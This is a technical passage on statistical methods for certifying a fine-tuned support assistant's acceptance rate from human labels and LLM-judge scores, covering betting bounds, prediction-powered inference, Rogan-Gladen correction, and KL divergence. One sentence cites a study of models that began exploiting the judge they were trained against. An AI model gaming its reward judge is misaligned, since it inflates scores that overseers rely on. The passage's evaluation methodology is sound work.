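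The logarithm contains 2/δ because the proof allots half of the permitted error to the average and half to the variance. The formula gives 0.685 for the graded scores, two points better than Hoeffding. For the pass/fail version of the same labels it gives 0.799, which is worse than Hoeffding because the final term is 0.043 at 200 labels whatever the variance is. With that many labels, the formula beats Hoeffding's only if the standard deviation is below about 0.23. The final term shrinks much faster than the rest as $n$ grows, so with 2,000 labels a standard deviation below 0.38 is enough.

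Waudby-Smith and Ramdas get a tighter bound by going back to Hoeffding's proof and replacing the exponential. They describe the result as a game. To test a candidate value $m$, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the labels will average more than $m$. Each label multiplies the gambler's money by $1 + \lambda(X_i - m)$, so after $n$ labels it amounts to

$$K(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda(X_i - m)\big),$$

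where the stake λ is a number between 0 and $1/m$, so that the money can never go negative. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the money averages exactly 1. By Markov's inequality it reaches 1/δ, here 20 units, at most 5% of the time. So the company can discard every $m$ at which the gambler ends up with 20 units or more, and $L$ is the value at which the money is exactly 20.

With a stake of 0.5 and the candidate $m$ = 0.70, each answer graded 3 multiplies the gambler's money by 0.90, each 4 by 1.025 and each 5 by 1.15. After all 200 labels the gambler has about 103 units, so 0.70 is ruled out. At $m$ = 0.75 the gambler loses money and ends with 0.73 units. The gambler ends with exactly 20 units at $m$ = 0.717.

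| Method | Five-point scores, average 0.75 | Pass/fail, average 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.663 | 0.813 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| Betting, stake 0.5 | 0.717 | 0.840 |
| Exact binomial | not applicable | 0.858 |
| Normal approximation (no guarantee) | 0.737 | 0.865 |

Betting gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding because the gambler's money averages exactly 1 when $m$ is correct. The corresponding averages in Hoeffding's proof are usually below 1, which wastes some of the permitted error. For pass/fail labels, the exact bound is still the best choice.

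The stake matters. With a stake of 1, the bound for the graded scores would have been 0.729. But the company can't try both and keep the better result, because the proof requires each stake to be settled before the label it applies to. What it can do is let the stake depend on *earlier* labels. For a sample of fixed size, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend

$$\lambda_i = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n\,\hat\sigma^2_{i-1}}},$$

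where $\hat\sigma^2_{i-1}$ estimates the variance from the labels before the $i$-th, and they cap the stake at a half or three quarters of $1/m$. The gambler bets more boldly when the scores have varied little so far. (Their formula is for a two-sided interval, and a one-sided bound can use 1/δ in place of 2/δ.) In their simulations, the advantage over Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein was largest when the scores had low variance and were lopsided.

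Low variance is common in this work because raters often give most answers the same grade, and paired differences between a fine-tuned model and its reference model are mostly zero if fine-tuning changed little. In both cases, the company should plan to use a betting bound and include the rule for setting the stake in the plan.

### Several answers to one prompt

The calculations so far assumed 200 different prompts. Suppose the company had instead taken 50 prompts, sampled four answers to each, and again had 180 of 200 accepted. Applying the exact bound to the 200 labels would still give 0.858, but this would not be a valid bound, because labels for answers to the same prompt are not independent.

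The *within-prompt correlation* ρ measures how strongly answers to one prompt succeed or fail together. It is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts, or $B/(B+W)$ in the notation used for planning the sample. With $m$ prompts and $k$ answers to each, the labels carry as much information about the average as

$$\frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At ρ = 0 the four answers are unrelated and all 200 labels count in full. At ρ = 1 the second, third and fourth answers add nothing, and 200 labels are worth 50. At ρ = 0.5 they are worth 200/2.5 = 80. The standard error is then 0.034 instead of 0.021.

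The correlation could easily be higher than 0.5. Arawjo ran six models on nine benchmarks, five times each, and found a median correlation of about 0.75 between repeated runs on the same item. At 0.75, the 200 labels would be worth about 62 independent ones. Benchmark questions mostly have one right answer, so free-form support answers might vary more between runs, but the company would have to measure that.

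Related prompts cause the same problem. Miller computed standard errors with and without allowing for groups on a reading test that has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The correct standard error was three times the naive one, so the test was worth only about 1,000 independent questions. On a mathematics test with each question translated into several languages, the ratio was 1.9. For the support assistant, the equivalent is one customer who asks ten questions in a row about the same broken printer. (Labels from the same rater can also be correlated, which needs separate treatment.)

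The usual remedy is a *clustered standard error*, which accounts for labels in the same group tending to deviate together. Miller recommends it, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, supports it for repeated answers to one item. It corrects the main mistake, but it still relies on a normal approximation, which now requires a large number of groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, neither plain nor clustered normal intervals reached their stated coverage on small data sets. Only intervals from a Bayesian model of the groups did, although the data were simulated from that same model.

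They write that they know of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such data, but there is a simple one when every prompt has the same number of answers. Averaging the four marks for each prompt gives 50 independent scores between 0 and 1 whose true average is μ, so the bounds for graded scores apply with $n$ = 50. Hoeffding's bound gives 0.727. If the 20 rejections fall on eight prompts (four on one, three on each of two others, and two on each of the remaining five), the betting bound with a stake of 0.5 gives 0.760, compared with 0.840 for the same stake and number of labels spread over 200 prompts. Treating the data as 72 acceptances out of 80 gives an exact binomial bound of 0.83, but without the guarantee, because the 80 depends on an estimate of ρ.

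### What an average hides

Suppose raters check 300 answers for advice that wipes a customer's files, and find none. Setting the chance of a clean sample, $(1-q)^n$ for a model with failure rate $q$, equal to δ gives an upper bound of

$$1 - \delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

At δ = 0.05 that is roughly $3/n$, so 300 answers without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the assistant answers 50,000 questions a month, a 1% failure rate would mean 500 wiped machines a month. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 labels without a single failure, which human raters are unlikely to provide.

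A single failure among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and getting back to 1% with one failure takes 473 labels. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) point out in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that a fixed-sample bound holds only at the number of labels chosen in advance, so the company can't decide to buy the extra 173 after seeing the failure. Deciding when to stop based on the results requires other methods.

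The average acceptance rate does not help detect rare, severe failures. Two assistants can both have a true reward of 0.90 even if one fails only by being vague and the other also wipes a customer's files once in 500 answers. With 200 labels, there is a 67% chance that no file-wiping answer appears in the sample. If one does appear, it counts as one of about 20 rejections, the same as a vague answer.

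So severe failures need their own label, tolerance and bound. If the company ships only when the average and the severe-failure rate both pass, each test can use δ = 0.05, because a model that breaks either limit passes the test for that limit at most 5% of the time. If the company wants to publish both bounds with 95% confidence that both are true, it has to divide the error between them. With δ = 0.025 for each, 300 answers without a severe failure give a bound of 1.2% on the severe-failure rate.

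A high overall acceptance rate can also hide a low rate for one group of customers. Suppose 20 of the 200 questions are in Spanish, and raters accept 12 of those answers and 168 of the other 180. The overall rate is still 90%, and $L$ is still 0.858. For Spanish speakers the observed rate is 60%, and with only 20 labels the exact lower bound is 0.39. A customer who will use the assistant mainly in Spanish should ask for a separate certificate, based on a random sample of Spanish questions large enough to give a useful bound.

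## Adding many judge scores to a few human labels

With 200 labels, 180 of them acceptances, the company's best guaranteed bound is 0.858. Judge scores cost almost nothing, so it makes sense to ask whether they can raise that figure. Suppose the company has replaced the judge that was 11 points too generous with a better one. The new judge marks the 200 answers that the raters marked:

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
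|---|---|---|---|
| Raters accept | 177 | 3 | 180 |
| Raters reject | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 186 | 14 | 200 |

The judge also marks a *judge-scored pool* of 10,000 other answers that the same fine-tuned model gave to questions from the same population. It approves 93% of the labelled answers and 93.5% of the pool.

If the company reported the judge's average of 93.5%, it would ignore the difference between the judge and the raters, which was 3 points on the labelled sample, give or take 1.7. With 10,000 scores, the standard error is a quarter of a point and the usual formula gives a lower bound of 93.1%. But that standard error covers only the difference between the judge's average on these answers and its average on all such answers. More judge scores would narrow the interval, but it would still be centred on the judge's average rather than the raters'.

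Real judges can be much further off. In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 568 conversations in which an AI assistant might have created a security risk. Experts had marked 52.5% of them as risky, and the judge marked 65.5%. Even the 95% intervals computed from the judge's verdicts alone missed the experts' figure.

### Correcting the judge's average

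Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which appeared in the journal *Science* in 2023, starts from the judge's average on the pool and corrects it by the judge's average error on the labelled answers. Write $G$ for the gold label, $J$ for the judge's score, $n$ for the number of labelled answers and $N$ for the size of the pool. The estimate is

$$\hat\mu_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pool}} J_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (G_i - J_i).$$

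In the example, $G-J$ is +1 on 3 answers, −1 on 9 and 0 on the other 188, so its average is −0.03. The estimate is 0.935 − 0.03 = 0.905.

This estimate is right on average, however bad the judge is. The first term averages $\mathbb{E}[J]$ and the second averages $\mathbb{E}[G]-\mathbb{E}[J]$, so they sum to $\mathbb{E}[G]$, which is μ. A judge that approved everything would add 1 in the first term and subtract 1 in the second, leaving the company with the plain average of its labels. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name *difference estimator*, as *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

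The cancellation works only if the labelled answers and the pool are random samples of the same answers and the company settles on the judge before seeing the labels. If staff read the 12 disagreements and adjust the judge's prompt until some of them disappear, the judge's error on those 200 answers will look smaller than its error on the pool. Arawjo compares even informal adjustments of this kind to p-hacking and advises tuning the judge on separate data.

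Because the pool and the labelled answers are independent, their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_{\text{PPI}}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(J)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G-J)}{n}.$$

With a large pool, the first term is close to zero. The second is small if the judge's errors vary little, even if the judge is far too generous on average. Here the errors have a variance of 0.059, compared with 0.09 for the labels. Adding the judge's scores to the labels lowers the standard error from 0.021 to 0.017 and raises the bell-curve lower bound from 0.865 to 0.876.

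### How much weight the judge should get

Plain PPI can also make things worse. If judge and raters are only weakly related, $G-J$ varies more than $G$ does, and the company would have done better to ignore the judge. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by giving the judge a weight λ (no relation to the betting stake):

$$\hat\mu_\lambda = \bar G + \lambda\,\big(\bar J_{\text{pool}} - \bar J_{\text{labelled}}\big).$$

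At λ = 0 the estimate is the average of the human labels, and at λ = 1 it is plain PPI. The judge approved 93% of the labelled answers and 93.5% of the pool, which suggests that the raters got slightly worse answers than usual. The estimate should therefore go up a little, and λ determines by how much.

For any λ fixed in advance the estimate is still unbiased, since the bracket averages zero. Its variance is

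$$\frac{\sigma_G^2 - 2\lambda C + \lambda^2\sigma_J^2}{n} + \frac{\lambda^2\sigma_J^2}{N},$$

where $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_J$ are the standard deviations of labels and judge scores, and $C$ is their *covariance*, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. Dividing $C$ by both standard deviations gives the *correlation* ρ, which runs from −1 to 1. The variance is a quadratic in λ, and it is smallest at

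$$\lambda^* = \frac{C}{\sigma_J^2\,(1+n/N)} = \frac{\rho\,\sigma_G}{\sigma_J\,(1+n/N)}.$$

Putting this value back in gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_{\lambda^*}) = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{\rho^2}{1+n/N}\right).$$

Since $\sigma_G^2/n$ is the variance from labels alone, a large pool of judge scores multiplies the effective number of labels by $1/(1-\rho^2)$. This factor depends only on the correlation $\rho$, so the judge's generosity doesn't affect it.

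The correlation in the company's table is 0.63. With just 12 disagreements, the second decimal is mostly noise, so the company rounds down to 0.6. The standard deviations are 0.30 for the labels and 0.247 for the pool's scores, so the best weight is about 0.72. The estimate is then 0.90 + 0.72 × 0.005, or about 0.904. The standard error is 0.0171, and the approximate lower bound is again 0.876. Using labels alone would take about 309 of them to reach the same standard error.

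An unlimited pool of judge scores would raise the equivalent number of human labels only from 309 to 312, so the current pool is big enough. But a small pool can limit how much a good judge helps. In a simulation by Merad and colleagues where judge scores and human labels had a correlation of 0.9, 500 labels and 1,000 judge scores were worth about 1,100 labels. With an unlimited pool, the same formula gives more than 2,600.

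Their real judge had a correlation of about 0.59 with the experts, close to the company's. With 100 expert labels and 468 further judge verdicts, the formula predicts the equivalent of 140 labels. They measured between 143 and 157 across three designs, two of which did not use simple random sampling to choose the answers to label.

### What a guaranteed version would give

All these PPI bounds use the normal approximation. Merad and colleagues suggest at least 50 labels as a rule of thumb, and the company has 200. But the correction depends on only 12 disagreements, so the approximation may be less reliable than it would usually be with 200 labels.

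A simple way to get a real guarantee is to bound the two parts of plain PPI separately and split the permitted error probability between them. Suppose the company allots 0.005 to the pool and 0.045 to the judge's errors. The exact binomial lower bound for the pool is 0.928. The judge's errors lie between −1 and 1, so the betting bound applies, and with a stake of 0.5 it gives a lower bound of −0.080 on their average. Adding the two bounds gives an overall lower bound of 0.849 (before rounding, 0.9284 − 0.0798).

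That is lower than the 0.858 the company got from the exact bound on its labels alone. With ten times as many labels, ten times as many judge scores and a smaller stake of 0.25, the two approaches give nearly the same bound, 0.889 with the judge and 0.888 without. A cleverer combination would probably do better. Still, the exact binomial bound is hard to beat for a few hundred pass/fail labels with high acceptance, and the judge mostly helps people who can accept an approximate error rate.

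### Modelling the judge's errors instead

A different approach comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen worked out in 1978 how to estimate the prevalence of a disease from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. The judge has a *sensitivity* $q_1$, the share of acceptable answers it approves, and a *specificity* $q_0$, the share of unacceptable answers it rejects. Its approval rate is then

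$$p = q_1\mu + (1-q_0)(1-\mu),$$

and solving for μ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate,

$$\hat\mu_{\text{RG}} = \frac{\hat p - (1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1 - (1-\hat q_0)}.$$

From the company's table, the sensitivity is 177/180, or 98.3%, and the specificity is 11/20, or 55%. With a 93.5% approval rate on the pool, the estimate is 0.909.

The standard error has to allow for uncertainty in all three inputs. By the formula that Lee and colleagues use, it is 0.025, larger than the 0.021 from labels alone. With 10,200 judge scores added, the company would get only the precision of 140 labels alone. One reason is that the specificity is estimated from only 20 answers. Another is that the estimator divides by $\hat q_1-(1-\hat q_0)$, here 0.53, which nearly doubles every error in the numerator.

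Rogan-Gladen also wastes information, because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates and does not use the fact that raters accepted 90% of a random sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that Rogan-Gladen's variance in large samples is higher than plain PPI's unless the judge is perfect. They also show that fitting the error rates and μ jointly to all the data, by maximum likelihood, does as well as the best-weighted PPI++ when labels and scores are pass/fail. The loss therefore comes from estimating the error rates separately and plugging them in, rather than from modelling them at all.

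On real data, Rogan-Gladen can give much wider intervals than PPI or PPI++. Chen and colleagues took votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, for three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes per pair. They treated a random tenth of the votes as labelled and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Over 1,000 random splits, 90% intervals for the win rate had average widths of 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with plain PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen. The win rate itself can only range from 0 to 1. The judges were weak, with sensitivity and specificity that added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where guessing scores 1 and a perfect judge scores 2.

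Lee and colleagues work out when Rogan-Gladen beats human labels alone. With equal sensitivity and specificity $q$ and plenty of data, the condition is

$$\mu(1-\mu) \ge \frac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2}.$$

For a model at 50%, $q$ has to be at least 85%. For one at 90%, like the support assistant, it has to be about 93%, and the company's judge falls far short of that on unacceptable answers. The reason to accept the higher variance is that the method stays unbiased when the labelled answers and the pool have different acceptance rates, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. That could be useful if the labels came from another model's answers, but it doesn't help when the company labels a random sample of the answers it wants to certify.

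### The "Noisy but Valid" test

Feng and colleagues build their certification test from the same two error rates, expressed in terms of failures. Their test first estimates how often the judge flags an answer that raters reject (the true positive rate, TPR, here 0.55) and one that raters accept (the false positive rate, FPR, here 0.017). It then translates the tolerated failure rate α into the flag rate that the judge would produce for a model failing exactly that often:

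$$\alpha' = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\alpha.$$

For the company's tolerance of 25%, α′ is 15%. The test then subtracts 1.645 standard errors, which account for the uncertainty in both error rates, to get a threshold of 10.2%. The judge flagged 6.5% of the pool, below the threshold, so the model passes.

To compare this with the other bounds, we can lower α until the model no longer passes, which happens at about 14.8%. This amounts to certifying an acceptance rate of 85.2%.

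| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone, exact binomial | 0.900 | – | 0.858 |
| Labels alone, normal approximation | 0.900 | 0.021 | 0.865 |
| PPI, normal approximation | 0.905 | 0.017 | 0.876 |
| PPI++, normal approximation | 0.904 | 0.017 | 0.876 |
| PPI, with a guarantee | 0.905 | – | 0.849 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.909 | 0.025 | 0.868 |
| "Noisy but Valid" test | – | – | 0.852 |
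| Judge alone (wrong) | 0.935 | 0.002 | 0.931 |

The Rogan-Gladen bound is higher than the normal bound from labels alone only because the Rogan-Gladen estimate happened to be higher. The test gives a lower figure than Rogan-Gladen because it computes its margin for a model at the tolerance, where the poorly measured TPR has a larger effect.

Feng and colleagues show that their test is more powerful than testing the human labels directly, meaning that it passes good models more often, only if $(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2$ exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on both error rates, the tolerance and the model's true failure rate. For the support assistant, $(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2$ is 0.28 and the threshold is 1.83, so the company should leave the judge out of this test. In their experiments, which included toxicity classifiers and a chat model, their test was more powerful than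 direct testing when the judge was good. PPI was usually more powerful than their test, especially with poor judges.

They present the lower power as a tradeoff, since the two error rates show in which direction a judge fails and help a company choose between judges. They also tried an idealised version with the error rates known exactly, and it outperformed PPI, so most of the power is lost in estimating those rates. But the company can read the same error rates off its table and still use PPI for the bound.

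The method is "valid" in a weaker sense than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract claims control of false certifications in finite samples, but the theorem behind that claim limits their rate to δ plus a remainder. The remainder shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of three counts: the pool, the labelled answers that raters accepted and those that they rejected. The theorem doesn't give the constant of proportionality. With 20 rejected answers, one over the square root is 0.22, more than four times δ, so the theorem alone can't rule out an error rate far above 5%. The margin is also a normal quantile times an estimated standard error, the same construction that certified a model as perfect after 200 acceptances out of 200.

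If the judge had flagged all 20 rejected answers, the TPR's share of the margin would also have been zero, although a judge that catches only 86% of bad answers gets 20 out of 20 about 5% of the time. Feng and colleagues list the normal approximation as a limitation for tiny calibration sets and rare failures, and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds instead. Their simulated error rates stayed close to 5%, which is decent evidence that the test works in ordinary conditions but not the guarantee that a certificate needs. PPI's usual interval lacks that guarantee too, although Angelopoulos and colleagues openly state their coverage result as a large-sample limit.

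### Why a judge rarely saves more than half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for pass/fail labels and scores, no unbiased estimate that uses a random labelled sample and a pool of judge scores has a lower variance than PPI++ at its best weight. The factor $1/(1-\rho^2)$ is therefore the largest gain any such method can get from the judge, and a larger gain would require a larger ρ.

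Their main theorem bounds ρ² for the newest models. If the judge agrees with the raters at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model's answers are acceptable, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can then at most double the effective number of labels, no matter how many scores the company collects.

For example, suppose the assistant gives 100 bad answers in every 1,000, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. If the judge rejects all 100 bad answers, it also rejects 100 good ones. If it rejects only 60 of the bad answers, the 40 it misses count as mistakes, so it also rejects 60 good ones. Either way, half of its rejections are wrong. In the first case, which is the better one, ρ² is 0.44, so 200 human labels combined with many judge scores give as precise an estimate as 360 human labels alone.

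The company's judge is a little better than this, since it errs on 6% of answers while the assistant fails on 10%. Dorner and colleagues extend the theorem to a judge whose error rate is ε times the model's, and the ceiling becomes 2/ε, or 3.3 here. The actual gain is about 1.5. If the next version of the assistant fails on 5% of answers and the judge still errs on 6%, the ceiling returns to 2.

In their experiments the factor nearly always stayed below 2, and often well below. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbots' answers, the factor with GPT-4 as judge came close to 2 for some models but never exceeded it. Replacing Llama-3.1-405B's yes-or-no verdicts with graded scores, the probability it gave to the tested model's answer, raised the factor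 for every model, but it was still below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5.

The theorem assumes that judging is about as hard as answering, but judging is often easier. For example, a judge that can run the suggested fix on a test machine may be right far more often than the assistant. A company with plenty of old labels could also train a specialised judge. Sampling separately within groups of questions could help too, though Dorner and colleagues found that it rarely exceeded a factor of two for leading models.

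### When the judge costs more than it adds

Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that PPI++ intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". This holds in the limit of many labels. With few labels, the company has to estimate λ from those same labels, and the error in that estimate adds variance.

Mani and colleagues calculate how much. If labels and judge scores both follow a bell curve and the pool is unlimited, PPI++ has a lower variance than labels alone only when the correlation, ignoring its sign, is above

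$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}.$$

The threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.07 for 200. A judge whose correlation is below the threshold does little harm at the company's sample size, since even a judge with no correlation would raise the variance by only half a percent.

A bigger problem is that the reported interval doesn't show the harm. The usual variance estimate treats λ as if it were known, and Mani and colleagues show that this makes it always lower than the estimate for labels alone, even when the true variance is higher. A company that compares the two intervals will therefore always see an apparent improvement. In a test on protein data, with a correlation of 0.81 and 20 labels, intervals of this kind contained the true value only 87% of the time, clearly less often than intervals from the labels alone.

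Using the same labels twice also introduces a bias. For pass/fail scores, their formula for it reduces to

$$\frac{\lambda\,(2p-1)}{n},$$

where $p$ is the judge's approval rate. For the support assistant it is +0.3 points. Whenever the judge approves more than half of the answers and agrees with raters more than chance would, the bias is upward, which is the dangerous direction for a lower bound. Set against a gain of about one point from using the judge at all, 0.3 is not negligible.

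*Cross-fitting* removes the bias. The company splits the labels into halves, estimates λ on each half, applies it to the other half and averages the two results. Each estimate of λ is less reliable because it uses only half the labels, and in the bell-curve case the threshold rises to $1/\sqrt{n/2-2}$, or 0.10 for 200 labels. Mani and colleagues also give an exact variance for any kind of data. For the company's figures, with ρ = 0.6 and an unlimited pool, this variance implies that 200 labels are worth about 267 instead of 312. The loss is this large because each half has only about ten rejected answers for estimating λ.

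Fixing λ beforehand avoids both problems. At λ = 0.5, the company's labels would be worth about 294 labels without the judge, close to the 309 at the ideal weight. The variance changes little near its minimum, so a rough guess from an earlier project is good enough, as long as the company writes it into the plan. But the guess must be based on a judge known to be decent. With the same spread of labels and scores, λ = 1 would give a higher variance than labels alone if the correlation were below about 0.42.

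Arawjo derives rules of thumb from simulations with evalstats, a Python package for evaluation statistics. A judge is worth using if ρ² is at least about 0.4, and not if it is below 0.2. At 0.4, adding the judge's scores made the human labels as informative as 1.57 times as many labels alone on average, and 1.36 times as many in the worst case. He recommends at least 30 human labels and treats 15 as an absolute minimum. The company's judge, with a ρ² of 0.36, is just below the 0.4 threshold, which fits the modest gain in the example.

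Arawjo also warns about a judge that agrees with the raters on every labelled answer. PPI then treats the judge as perfect, because an error that never varies in the sample adds nothing to the variance. By the exact bound, a judge that agrees on 30 out of 30 answers could still be wrong on up to 9.5% of answers overall. He suggests adding two made-up items to the labelled set, one that the judge scores too high and one that it scores too low, and disclosing them.

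### Why high agreement isn't enough

Many published studies report that a judge agrees well with people and then run their statistics on the raw judge scores. The company's judge would count as agreeing well, since it matches the raters on 94% of answers. Its Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, is 0.62, just inside the range researchers call "substantial". But its scores are still about 3 points too high on average, and it approves nearly half of the bad answers.

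A judge's bias depends on the direction of its errors, which the agreement rate doesn't measure. If a judge makes 12 errors in 200 judgments, nine in one direction and three in the other, the score is off by 3 points. If the errors split evenly, they cancel out. Dorner and colleagues show that, for a model scoring between 6% and 94%, a judge with 94% agreement can be off by as much as 6 points in either direction. If it is 6 points too generous to one model and 6 points too harsh to another, it can reverse a true difference of almost 12 points. They also ranked models on MMLU using Llama-3-70B's answers as the answer key. Llama-3-70B gets 79% of the questions right, and the resulting order of the top ten models was badly scrambled.

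High agreement doesn't make a judge useful for PPI either. If raters accept 97% of a model's answers and a judge approves 97% at random, the two agree 94% of the time. The judge has zero bias, but its scores have zero correlation with the raters', so they add no information to the labels.

Raw judge scores are most misleading when used to compare models. Suppose fine-tuning left the acceptance rate at 90% but made the answers longer, and the judge is biased toward longer answers. It approves 93% of the fine-tuned model's answers and 90% of the reference model's, and it agrees with raters on at least 94% of answers for each model. With 10,000 answers from each model, the apparent improvement of 3 points is more than seven standard errors from zero.

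Arawjo's simulations confirm that this is a general problem. On five-point scales, raw judge scores produced the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers describe as "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when the judge has little random error. For pass/fail scores, a higher kappa reduced the false-positive rate, but at a kappa of 0.81 the rate was still about 37%, compared with a nominal 5%. PPI kept it near 5% throughout. Comparing two models with PPI requires human labels on both models' answers, because the judge's error can differ from one model to the other.

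## Whether labels and judge calibration from before fine-tuning can be reused

Every bound so far has used fresh labels on the fine-tuned model's answers. Suppose the company also has 2,000 labels from the spring, when raters marked the reference model's answers. These labels show how often the judge approves good answers and how often it approves bad ones, which is the judge's *calibration*. Only the model has changed since then. The customers' questions, the raters' instructions and the judge are the same, so the company might be able to collect fewer new labels by reusing the old ones, or at least the old calibration.

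How well either works depends on how far fine-tuning has moved the model's answers. KL divergence is the usual measure of that movement, but the term also appears in a different kind of bound, and people sometimes confuse the two uses.

### Two quantities called KL

For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\ln\frac{P}{Q}\right].$$

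It is zero when the two are identical and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train the support assistant, $P$ is the fine-tuned model's probability distribution over answers to a question, and $Q$ is the reference model's. The training penalty limits the divergence between $P$ and $Q$.

In PAC-Bayes bounds, $P$ and $Q$ are distributions over *models*. These bounds apply when the same data are used to choose a model and to test it. $P$ is the weight given to each candidate model before seeing the data, and $Q$ is the weight afterwards, shifted towards the models that did well. The margin grows with the divergence between $Q$ and $P$.

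Tang, Chen and He (2026) use both the divergence between weights and the RLHF divergence in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. For a model fixed in advance, their sampling error contains $\ln(4/\delta)$. For a model chosen with the evaluation data, this becomes $\ln(8/\delta)$ plus the divergence between weights, which is $\ln M$ when choosing one of $M$ equally weighted checkpoints. The RLHF divergence enters separately, and only because they bound the reward minus the training penalty. It drops out of the sampling error when the penalty's weight is zero.

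When a frozen model is tested on fresh labels, the bound on its acceptance rate doesn't depend on how far fine-tuning moved it from its reference model. If raters accept 180 of 200 answers, the exact lower bound is 0.858 whether that distance is 0 or 30 nats, because the binomial calculation requires only a fixed acceptance rate and independent draws. Fine-tuning may well have changed the acceptance rate, but the fresh labels measure the new rate directly. Adding 30 nats to the logarithm in Hoeffding's formula would needlessly lower its bound from 0.813 to 0.613.

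### What the distance from the reference model can bound

The RLHF divergence does limit how much the true reward can have changed. For scores between 0 and 1, the average can't move by more than the largest difference in probability that the two models give to any set of answers. Pinsker's inequality bounds that difference, so

$$|\mu - \mu_{\text{ref}}| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses the same inequality to bound the change in true reward under best-of-n sampling. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves a square-root limit on improvement for a wider class of rewards, and notes that no training algorithm can exceed it.

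Both papers focus on an upper bound on the gain from training, but a certificate needs a lower bound on the fine-tuned model's true reward. If the reference model's true reward is known to be 0.74, the fine-tuned model's must be at least 0.64 at 0.02 nats and at least 0.24 at 0.5 nats. From 2 nats upward, the allowed change is 1, so the bound excludes nothing.

A better inequality wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose the reference model has a 26% chance of giving an unacceptable answer to each question. A second model that gives only those unacceptable answers, in the same proportions, has a true reward of zero and is $\ln(1/0.26)$ = 1.35 nats away from the reference model.

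Fine-tuning can easily go further than that, because the divergences of successive words add up. Raising one of two equally likely words from 50% to 66% adds about 0.05 nats, and an equivalent change at each of 200 words adds about 10. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models against judges without a KL penalty. In the two pairings compared on this measure, the models had moved between 5 and 16 nats from their starting point when they began to exploit the judge.

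*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the inequality with an exact result. If training reaches the best tradeoff between reward and penalty, the gain in reward depends on the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The reward here is the one that training maximised, which for the company is the proxy. The paper also shows how to express the gain using only the reference model's answers. To estimate a gain in *true* reward from those answers, the company would have to reweight its old labels.

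### Reweighting the old labels

Reweighting, or *importance sampling*, gives each old answer the weight

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where π and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the fine-tuned and reference models' probabilities for answer $y$ to question $x$. If the fine-tuned model is three times as likely to give an answer, its label counts three times. The average of $w$ times the label is an unbiased estimate of the fine-tuned model's true reward, as long as the reference model could have produced everything the fine-tuned model writes.

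An unbiased estimate can still be too unreliable to use. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the method needs about $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ draws when the logarithm of the weight doesn't vary too much. The estimate is close to the truth with many more draws than that and unreliable with many fewer.

| Distance from reference | Largest possible change in true reward | Old labels at which reweighting starts to work |
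|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 nats | 1 (no limit) | 7 |
| 5 nats | 1 | 150 |
| 10 nats | 1 | 22,000 |
| 16 nats | 1 | 9 million |

These are thresholds for getting a sensible answer at all. A margin of a few points takes many more labels.

The proof of the lower limit uses the simplest case, in which every answer is acceptable. The estimate is then the average weight, which should be 1. But most of the fine-tuned model's probability lies on answers that the reference model rarely writes. A small sample contains none of these, so nearly all its weights are tiny and the estimate is far too low.

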